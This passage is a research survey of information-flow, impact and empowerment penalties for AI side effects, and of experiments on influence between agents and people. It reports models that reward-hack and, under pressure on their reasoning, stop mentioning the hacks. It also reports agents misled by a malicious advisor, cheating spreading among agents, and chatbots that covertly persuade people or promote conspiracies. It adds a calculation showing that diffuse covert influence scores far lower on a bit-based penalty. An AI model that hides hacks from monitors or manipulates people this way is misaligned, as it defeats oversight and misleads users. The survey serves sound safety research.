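Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated two of these incentives in 2018 and 2019, in small grid worlds with simple learning agents. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes on each of 20 random seeds and scored its behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (desired). For each penalty, they tried eight values of the strength $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best, so the failures weren't caused by a poor choice among those eight.

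In the sushi restaurant, the agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while one penalised for lost reachability, measured from the starting state, took the dish and scored 0. In the vase-rescue task, the unpenalised agent scored 0.98, but with several of the penalties measured against a do-nothing baseline, the agent put the vase back and scored 0. Both problems disappeared when the baseline assumed that the agent had skipped only its latest action.

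Most information-flow measures would not give the agent an incentive to take the sushi, because they don't count changes that happen without the agent. The on-or-off coin would give it an incentive to put the vase back, because an intact vase shows that the agent was on and a broken one doesn't.

Penalties on lost reachability did help with the box that can get stuck in a corner, raising the agent's score from 0 to close to 1. But an agent with a cruder penalty, based only on whether it could return to the baseline state, still scored 0. Moving the box in any direction made return impossible, so every route to the goal incurred the same maximum penalty and the agent took the shortest.

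### When every action has the maximum impact

Arbital describes the same failure on the scale of the universe. Twitching a thumb moves atoms, and their gravity very slightly affects other atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If impact is the number of variables an action affects, every action affects all $N$ of them:

$$R(a) = R_{\text{spec}}(a) - \lambda N$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. If doing nothing is exempt, the AI does nothing when $\lambda N$ is larger than the reward for its most rewarding action. When $\lambda N$ is smaller, it takes that action, whatever the side effects, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it choose a gentler one.

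Information measures can reach their maximum in the same way. A detailed enough record of the air in a room, like the bystander's notebook, would bring the flow to its maximum whether or not the AI's actions were harmful. In the on-or-off coin example, the flow would reach its maximum of 1 bit once the record included the warmth of the AI's processors.

In chaotic systems, this problem extends beyond distant atoms. One question raised on Arbital is why it should matter to an AI whether it causes a hurricane on purpose, if anything it does will change next year's weather. Lindner and colleagues note that the problem is most serious when ordinary actions, such as moving around, set off the chaos. If only unusual actions do, such as firing an onboard weapon, the penalty can prevent them without stopping the AI from working.

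Such a penalty may cause more problems with more capable AIs. Lindner and colleagues expect an AI that predicts consequences in detail to have a stronger incentive to do nothing. Arbital describes the opposite problem. During training, an AI may know only a few ways its actions affect the world, so it learns to avoid side effects as intended. Later it learns that everything affects everything, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between its options. Either prediction could be right, depending on whether doing nothing is still exempt from the penalty.

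Recording the world less precisely helps with distant atoms, but Lindner and colleagues point out that even coarse records show a change in the weather. An advanced AI might also switch to a more detailed description on its own, because it makes better predictions that way.

A penalty with no upper limit can go wrong even if it is small for most actions. According to Arbital, someone proposed an impact penalty in the form of a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An AI with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. The divergence from a do-nothing forecast has the same problem because it can be infinite.

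Penalties don't have to make an AI passive. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with penalties for particular actions that a program can check for took one sixth as many destructive actions as agents rewarded only for results, and issued more productive commands overall. The paper recommends penalizing only concrete, checkable actions and pairing each penalty with credit for a safe alternative. An information-flow penalty includes no such credit, and it applies to a statistical property of everything the AI does, so somebody would still have to specify the destructive actions.

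### A penalty on written reasoning

No laboratory has reported training a large language model against an information-flow penalty, but Google has some evidence of what can happen when training penalises a sign of bad behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking, its reasoning often mentions it.

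Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training pressure reached this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

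In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. It was one small run, and the proxy was the model's own words rather than a number of bits. But bits are also only a proxy for what the designer cares about, and the chatty assistant, the share index and the damaged wiring are all ways to change the proxy without reducing the harm.

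### Measuring without penalizing

One way to avoid these incentives is to measure information flow without training the AI to lower it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the AI should ask its designer for feedback when an impact measure is high, especially when the task reward and the penalty conflict. In a similar proposal on Arbital, the AI lists all the large effects of a plan in order of size, and its operators decide which are acceptable.

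A monitor can also combine measures that are weak separately. In the earlier comparison of five AIs, no single measure was positive for all five. But for each AI, at least one of two measures, the strength of the cut wire and the on-or-off coin measure, was positive, so an operator who investigated a high value of either would have had a reason to look at all five AIs. A designer could use the sum of the two as a penalty, but the AI would then learn to lower both.

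Arbital's proposal works only if the list includes every effect people would consider large. Information flow alone doesn't meet that condition. If the billing company reviewed the conversations with the most bits, its staff would read many friendly answers and never reach the routine that deletes payment records.

The measure may affect training even if it is left out of the reward. If a developer discards every version of an AI that sets off the alarm, the version the developer keeps will score low, possibly because it is predictable. The developer can reduce this selection pressure by finding out what caused each alarm before deciding what to change.

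Monitoring can also become less reliable when nobody trains against it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning says. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Information flow is measured from a record of actions, so a model can't lower it by leaving something out of its reasoning. It would have to act differently, for instance by basing its actions on a share index.

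## What have experiments on influence between agents and people shown?

In experiments so far, the strength of an influence has been a poor guide to whether it helps or harms. The experiments fall into two groups that hardly overlap. Some compute an information measure such as transfer entropy, but most of these don't record harm. Others choose who receives an influence, usually at random, and measure what happens next, but don't measure information flow. No published study appears to have trained an agent under a penalty on the information flowing from its actions to the world.

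### Agents rewarded for influence

The best-known training experiment rewarded agents for influencing each other. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. Each agent can collect more apples by leaving the restraint or the cleaning to the others, so ordinary learning agents do badly.

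Some agents received extra reward for influence. For agent $k$, the extra reward was

$$c^k = \sum_{j\ne k} D\Big(p(a^j\mid a^k,s)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a}p(\tilde a\mid s)\,p(a^j\mid \tilde a,s)\Big)$$

Here $a^j$ is another agent's action, $s$ is the situation and $\tilde a$ runs over the actions that agent $k$ could have taken. The formula compares what the other agent is likely to do given $k$'s actual action with what it would do on average over $k$'s possible actions. The average value of this score equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues calculated the score by feeding alternative actions into the other agents' networks, so a common cause of both agents' actions could not produce a false score.

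Rewarding agents for influencing each other led to more cooperation. With this extra reward, the groups earned 190 points in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 without it. When each agent learned to predict the others instead of looking inside their networks, the groups earned 392 and 588.

In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open the box or keep eating apples. Ordinary agents never opened it, while agents rewarded for influence opened it in 88% of runs. The influence score rose sharply when the box opened, so a penalty on the same score would have discouraged the rescue.

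These games record harm only as lost points, and group totals can hide harm to one member. In Harvest, a group can score very well because one agent never learns to collect apples, which leaves more for the others. Jaques and colleagues discarded such runs and also reported totals adjusted for inequality. They caution that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way. When they let agents send messages, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so they would have learned to ignore a liar. Jaques and colleagues note that this protection may be missing when agents meet only once.

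### A robot, a persuader and a therapist

*Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used transfer entropy to find which of a robot's movements affect people. Six participants chatted with a person who appeared on a tablet mounted on a wheeled robot. The operator drove the robot forwards and backwards and turned it left and right. Eight sessions produced about 15 minutes of data.

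A small neural network predicted how far away the participant would be a tenth of a second later. It made one prediction from the last two seconds of distances and robot movements, and another with the first 1.5 seconds of movements hidden. The transfer entropy at each moment was the difference in uncertainty between the two predictions. It peaked when the robot finished moving forward, after which people tended to step back, and when the robot began to move away, which led people to follow. Turning had little effect.

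The operator could see the participant, and Jiang and colleagues don't report choosing the movements at random, so some of the flow may reflect the operator's reactions to the participant. They kept only positive peaks, and a noisy estimate will have some by chance. They also didn't record whether anyone was uncomfortable, and transfer entropy could be the same whether a robot backs a person into a corner or makes room for them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such measures could eventually guide a robot's decisions.

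In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) measured transfer entropy between speakers. They used a language model to predict what one person would say next, with and without the other person's earlier messages. Transfer entropy is how much those messages improved the prediction, in bits per token (a word or part of a word).

Goodall and colleagues measured information flow in 300 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. The flow from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. But a large flow didn't necessarily mean successful persuasion. The flow was lower when persuaders told personal stories or cited their credentials, perhaps because such material does little to predict the listener's reply. The donation data were too lopsided to correlate with the flow.

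Goodall and colleagues also studied 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a kind of therapy in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. Information flow from therapist to client averaged 0.76 bits per token in the 110 high-quality sessions and 1.62 in the 23 low-quality ones. They think that good therapists follow the client's lead, while poor ones steer the conversation. More influence went with better results in the apple games but with worse therapy, so a designer needs to know what the influence is for before deciding whether to penalize or reward it.

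Nobody assigned the therapists' styles, so the therapy result doesn't show that steering caused the poor sessions. Goodall and colleagues explain that a causal reading requires stable behaviour, no hidden common causes and an accurate language model. A conversation's topic could easily be a hidden common cause. Unstable behaviour produced the false links that Papadopoulos and Psannis found between learning agents that had never interacted.

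### Groups of language models

In a third experiment, Goodall and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write 3,000 conversations between two characters with opposing views, and specified whether each character was flexible or rigid. Flexible characters had slightly more influence on the other character's words than rigid ones did (0.52 versus 0.46 bits per token). The experimenters set these styles, so the difference comes from their instructions, but the conversations had no good or bad consequences.

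*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for information that agents provide only in combination, as the two staircase switches do. In groups of ten, GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so they have to take on different roles.

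Riedl ran 600 groups of agents through a small game with no harmful outcome, using three kinds of instructions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality, and some were also told to think about what the others might do. The last instruction made the groups' behaviour more coordinated, but success rates didn't differ significantly. Overlapping information and information available only in combination predicted success together, but neither did alone. Even in a game this small, Riedl had to reduce each guess to one of two values and look mostly at pairs of agents, because there were too few rounds to estimate more. On one test, only about 3.5% of groups individually showed significant coordination, fewer than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence came from pooling all the groups.

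*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to assess what single agents can do. It relies on a result that an agent's empowerment sets a minimum for its average reward if every state of the world is equally likely to be the one that earns a reward. That makes empowerment a measure of capability, including the capability to reach harmful states.

### Good and bad advice through the same channel

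Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did record harm. They gave six recent models three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses
- picking the best of four online listings, one of which was a real scam
- choosing which of four code changes would fix a security hole, when the other three left it open or added new ones

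Another model, GPT-5, sent the agent a suggestion at every step. GPT-5 always had the right answer, but it also had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. In both cases, the agent received the same kind of message, described as a suggestion from an outside advisor.

Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. There were only 24 different tasks, so the results for individual models are rough. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, lost 75 percentage points on the websites and 10 on the code.

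When asked, the agents could usually tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious suggestions at −0.47 on average and the helpful ones at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the advisor without checking. They then built a system that gets an independent rating of each suggestion and trusts the advisor less after bad ones. This raised performance under malicious advice by 36 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17. Even a defence that judges the content of each message therefore lost some of the benefit of good advice, and a defence that reduced all influence equally could not favour the helpful advisor.

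People can also be influenced toward either true or false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for it or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Telling the model to use only accurate information, which limits what it may say but not how much, greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

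### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Before submitting, agents in a team could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

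OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated. To separate the label's effect from the code's, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

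The effect also depended on which model read the file. The information was available to every model, but only some acted on it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one persistent cheater per network. On one problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on labels, because Vaid assigned only the original cheater. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat, so neighbours might sometimes cheat for the same reason without copying each other.

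Honest agents also influenced their teammates. When agents could see one cheater and the code had no label, 61 of 80 cheated. After one warning from an honest teammate, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Vaid counted broken rules rather than damage, since nobody relied on the code.

### Eight weeks or one conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence on people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, it argued against the existing views of some randomly chosen voters on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

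The open conversation shifted people's support for a payment of \$1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert argument's effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

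The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the relevant sentences totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. Timing may explain some of the gap between the covert and open conversations, because the open one took place just before the final questions.

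Velez and colleagues did not record harm, which would have been hard to define because the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so neither direction was the harmful one. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, which is a drawback for the chatbot's operator.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Experts who had practised against it could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. A penalty on influence would apply to this fundraising,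 even though most people would consider the donations a good result.

### The same effects in bits

None of these controlled experiments reported results in bits, but the results are easy to convert. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a subject, either an agent or a person, receives some influence. The mutual information between the coin and what the subject then does is the on-or-off measure from the earlier comparison of five AIs, applied to a single message or campaign. The opinion rows assume that support averages 50% across the two groups.

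| What the coin decides | Result without it | Result with it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an honest teammate posts a warning (Vaid) | 76% cheat | 15% cheat | 0.29 |
| Whether the file shows one accepted cheat (Vaid) | 44% cheat | 96% cheat | 0.27 |
| Whether the agent gets malicious advice (Robinson and colleagues) | 71% succeed | 31% succeed | 0.12 |
| Whether the agent gets helpful advice (Robinson and colleagues) | 71% succeed | 91% succeed | 0.05 |
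| Whether a person has one open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 39.5% agree | 60.5% agree | 0.03 |
| Whether a person gets eight weeks of covert argument (Velez and colleagues) | 49.5% agree | 50.5% agree | 0.00007 |

The warning that stopped most of the cheating has about as many bits as the example that spread it. Malicious advice scores higher than helpful advice only because the agents already solved most tasks, so helpful advice had less to improve. If the agents had solved 40% of the tasks unaided, the same final success rates would have given helpful advice the higher score.

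The size of the effect in bits also has little to do with the amount of text. At up to 15.6 bits per word, the 212 words in the open conversation could carry about 3,300 bits, but the effect on a person's answer is 0.03 bits.

Another problem, visible in the last two rows, is that a penalty on this measure would favour weak, covert influence on many people over strong, open influence on a few. For small effects, the number of bits grows with the square of the effect, so an effect 21 times as large has about 440 times as many bits. Suppose the 1-point estimate is right and a company covertly argues with a million voters, with a separate coin for each. It changes about 10,000 votes, for a total of 72 bits. Changing 10,000 votes through open conversations would take about 48,000 people and 1,500 bits.

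### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to training an agent with a penalty on information flow from its actions to the world. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) penalizes transfer entropy in the opposite direction, from the world to the agent's actions. This makes the agent rely less on what it observes, which is useful when gathering information takes a lot of resources. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalizes an agent for unpredictable sequences of actions, regardless of their effects. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the flow from an agent's actions to the next state of the world, under intervention, but uses it to help the agent find useful goals. Researchers have also rewarded assistants in training for increasing the empowerment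 of the people they help.

One useful test would require no training. Robinson and colleagues plan to release their test environments, so someone could rerun them and use the method of Goodall and colleagues to estimate the information flow, in bits, from the advisor's messages to the agent's replies. This would show whether the flow differs between malicious and helpful advice sent through the same channel.

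Testing the penalty itself would require a small world whose rules the experimenters know, so that they can calculate the flow exactly. The trapped-agent game is a good starting point, with the box moved so that opening it is the quickest way to the apples. In one version, opening the box frees the other agent to eat. In the other, the agent inside already has food and loses it when the box opens. The influence on the other agent's movements should be the same in both versions. The world should also contain a wall the agent can scribble on, which would produce a large but harmless flow, and a rarely useful lever that permanently destroys the apple trees.

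The experimenters would then train separate groups of agents:

1. with no penalty
2. with a penalty on directed information from the agent's actions to the world
3. with a penalty on the difference from a world in which the agent does nothing
4. with a penalty only on how random the agent's actions are
5. with an established penalty that doesn't use bits, such as one on lost reachability

The experimenters should try each penalty at many strengths. They would record harm to the other agent and harm to the trees separately, and would not use either measurement for training or choosing the strength. They should compare agents that collect about the same number of apples, because any penalty can prevent harm by stopping the agent from doing anything.

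The comparison between the penalties on directed information and on randomness matters most. If both reduce harm by the same amount, measuring the flow of information to the world has no benefit over making the agent predictable. If the directed-information penalty reduces harm more, comparing the two versions of the box will show whether it prevents the theft of food more often than it prevents the rescue.

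## What must be added to bits to separate harm from benefit?

Separating harm from benefit requires a judgement about what matters, which a number of bits doesn't include. Computer security researchers reached this conclusion about leaked secrets, and added a function for how much each guess is worth to an attacker. For an AI, the equivalent might be a list of goals people could have, or a score for each outcome. These additions separate some harm from some benefit, but each covers only part of what people care about.

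### Two leaky programs

Security researchers study programs that handle a secret, such as a password, and produce output that an attacker can see. They had largely settled on measuring leaks by the mutual information between the secret and the output. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) challenged this measure with two programs that leak almost the same number of bits, even though one is much more dangerous than the other.

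Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints the number 1. Program B always prints the last nine bits, so it leaks 9 bits. Program A leaks

$$\tfrac18\times 64+\tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87 = 8.17\text{ bits}$$

The first term comes from the one secret in eight that the program prints in full, and the second from the other seven, for which the attacker learns only that the secret isn't divisible by 8.

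Program B leaks slightly more, but an attacker who sees its output has only a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing the remaining 55 bits. An attacker who sees program A's output has a 1 in 8 chance of learning the whole secret. Smith argued that the number of bits a theory assigns to a leak should help people calculate how serious the threat is, and that mutual information doesn't do this.

Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, describes an alternative based on an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The leak is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output increases that chance. By this measure, program A leaks 61 bits and program B leaks 9.

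### What a guess is worth

Suppose an attacker wants only the last nine bits of the secret, which are the code to a safe. Program B always reveals the code, while program A gives the attacker about a 13% chance of getting it.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, deal with this by adding a function $g(w,x)$, which is what the guess $w$ is worth to the attacker when the secret is $x$. The function can also reward guesses that are merely close, or allow several tries. Their measure, g-leakage, compares the best expected gain after seeing the output $y$ with the best expected gain before:

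$$\log_2\frac{\sum_y \max_w\sum_x p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,g(w,x)}{\max_w\sum_x p(x)\,g(w,x)}$$

The table shows how the ranking of the two programs depends on what the attacker wants.

| Measure | Program A (bits) | Program B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 | 9 |
| g-leakage, attacker wants the whole secret | 61 | 9 |
| g-leakage, attacker wants the last nine bits | 6.02 | 9 |

A designer can do the same for an AI by assigning a loss to each outcome. In the earlier example of two hospitals, suppose a death has a loss of 1 and a recovery has a loss of 0. The drug then lowers the expected loss from 0.9 to 0.1 in the first hospital and raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second, although the information flow is the same in both. But a designer who knows the losses and the probabilities can calculate the expected loss without using bits.

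Bits might still be useful to a designer who doesn't know the losses. Alvim and colleagues proved that the most a program could leak to an attacker with one guess at the whole secret is also a limit on its g-leakage for any other aim. Program B, for example, can multiply any attacker's expected gain by at most $2^9$, or 512. Similar reasoning applies to an AI. If no outcome is more than $2^x$ times as likely with the AI on as with it off, then

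$$\text{expected loss with the AI on}\;\le\;2^x\times\text{expected loss with the AI off}$$

This limit, unlike the one based on Pinsker's inequality, doesn't require an estimate of the worst possible loss. If a \$1 billion power cut has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening tonight, the expected loss is \$100,000, and a limit of 1 bit holds it to at most \$200,000. But the limit restricts good outcomes too. An AI that raises a patient's chance of recovery from 1% to 90% needs 6.5 bits, and a designer who allows 6.5 bits for every outcome also allows the AI to make a power cut 90 times as likely.

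### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to decide which information matters without asking anyone. They count only the information that a system needs in order to keep existing. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the mutual information between the system and its surroundings.
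2. Measure the system's viability, which is high when the system's later state has low entropy. A living body stays within a narrow range of states, while a dead one can decay into a huge number of them.
3. Scramble the correlations between the system and its surroundings, leaving each otherwise unchanged, and see how much the viability changes.
4. Find the smallest amount of mutual information that would keep the viability at its original level. This amount is the semantic information.

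Suppose a squirrel remembers 3 bits about which of eight trees hides its nuts and 100 bits about the pattern of bricks in a wall. If scrambling its memory of the wall doesn't affect its survival, only the 3 bits are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use transfer entropy to define semantic information that a system gathers over time.

Scrambling can distinguish the two AIs that treated patients with one of two diseases. One AI always gave the right drug and the other always gave the wrong one, but cutting the wire gave both a score of 1 bit. Scrambling the match between diagnosis and drug would kill half of the first AI's patients and save half of the second AI's, which shows that the match was keeping the first group alive and killing the second.

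The designer still has to choose whose survival counts, because a tumour is also a system that needs information to persist. Survival also leaves out most of what people want. Nobody needed the car rental companies' database to stay alive. An AI could also keep people alive by locking them indoors.

### The power people keep

Another approach is to measure how well people can achieve whatever they might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Heitzig and Potham, proposes such a measure of an individual's power. For each goal $g$ on a list, let $c_g$ be the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, optionally reduced if it would take a long time. The person's power is

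$$\text{power}=\log_2\sum_g c_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ (zeta) is a number above 1. With $\zeta=2$, a person who could be certain of achieving any of four goals has 2 bits of power. A person who could be certain of only two of them has 1 bit, and a person with a 50% chance at each of the four has 0 bits. Dependable control over a few things therefore counts for more than undependable control over many. If every goal is out of reach, power is minus infinity.

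Power is in bits, but it isn't an information flow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how it relates to the measures that are. They consider a person who has one of $N$ goals and a robot that doesn't know which. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the person's goal, $G$, and everything that then happens, $\xi$ (xi). Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

$$B\;\le\;I(G;\xi)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}$$

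Here $A$ is the person's actions, $I(A\to\xi)$ is the directed information from those actions to the world, and $\mathfrak{E}$ is the person's empowerment. $B$ is a minimum that rises with the person's power.

The last inequality follows from the definition of empowerment as the maximum directed information. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The minimum $B$ comes from imagining an observer who guesses the person's goal by looking at which goal was achieved. If people usually achieve their goals, the guess is usually right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality turns its accuracy into bits. When $\zeta=1$, speed doesn't matter and $e$ is the average chance of failure, it gives

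$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. $B$ is zero if people fail at least as often as random guessing would. The argument also assumes that no course of events achieves two of the goals at once.

Power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but empowerment guarantees no power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has four possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. The robot can let the person do one of two things for three steps:

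- **Play with a board of seven switches.** At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, which makes eight options and 3 bits. Over three steps this gives 9 bits of empowerment, but the doors stay locked and none of the goals is achievable.
- **Enter any room.** The person can enter one of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. There are 13 possible courses of events, so empowerment is only $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits, but the person can be certain of achieving any of the four goals.

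A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches. Adding more switches or more steps makes its preference for them stronger.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee power either, as the earlier example of the rewired interface showed. In a numerical version, a person has two possible goals and an interface that works 90% of the time. When it fails, the same thing happens whichever goal the person had, so the events reveal 0.9 bits about the goal. If somebody swaps the interface's two functions, the events still reveal 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, and the minimum $B$ falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

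These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states and no useless switches or swapped functions. Even so, the best state for the person was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments, and the same under goal revelation and $B$ in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor an AI that people already use. The operator needs to know how often people achieve their goal and how often a session would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. Suppose the rates are 80% and 10%. The divergence between them means that events carry at least 1.97 bits of information about people's goals. If people never got what they wanted, the minimum would still be 0.15 bits, so the operator should look at the two rates as well as the bits. They advise against training an AI to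 increase the number of bits, because rewarding a system for its score on a measurement corrupts the measurement.

### Assistants that maximise empowerment

Several researchers have trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without working out what the person wants. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for the variety of end states a person could reach, because empowerment itself was too slow to compute. The assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft in a user study. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a method that works in larger environments.

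These successes are consistent with the example of the switches, because being able to steer a spacecraft is useful for almost anything a pilot might want to do. The danger arises when an assistant can give people many kinds of control that serve none of their goals.

Other people can also lose out. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. The assistant might, for example, clear the user's path by pushing boxes into the bystander's. Maximising both people's empowerment together reduced this problem but left the user somewhat worse off. Somebody therefore has to decide whose power counts and how to weigh one person's against another's, and a measurement in bits cannot settle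 either question.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation is the penalty that Turner and colleagues built from other reward functions. For each extra, or "auxiliary", goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could do at that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, $a_0$:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

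Breaking a vase adds to the penalty if any of the goals requires the vase. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so an agent that disabled its own off switch would be penalized for becoming better able to pursue almost any goal.

The method has worked outside small hand-built grids. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent had to create or remove certain patterns, and careless moves could destroy others. Using only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of performance.

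A random goal can be useful because different goals often depend on the same things, such as working equipment and open routes. But the penalty measures the agent's abilities, and people can suffer without those abilities changing. For example, an AI could cut off a home's heating for a winter night, restore it in the morning, and end up with the same options as before.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own rating of the action. Instead of fixing the strength of the penalty in advance, they adjust it after every step:

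$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss the action caused, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, a full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps cancel out one full violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below $\alpha$, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof requires a default action that never causes loss, and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from that default. The agent then always chooses the default once $\lambda$ is high enough.

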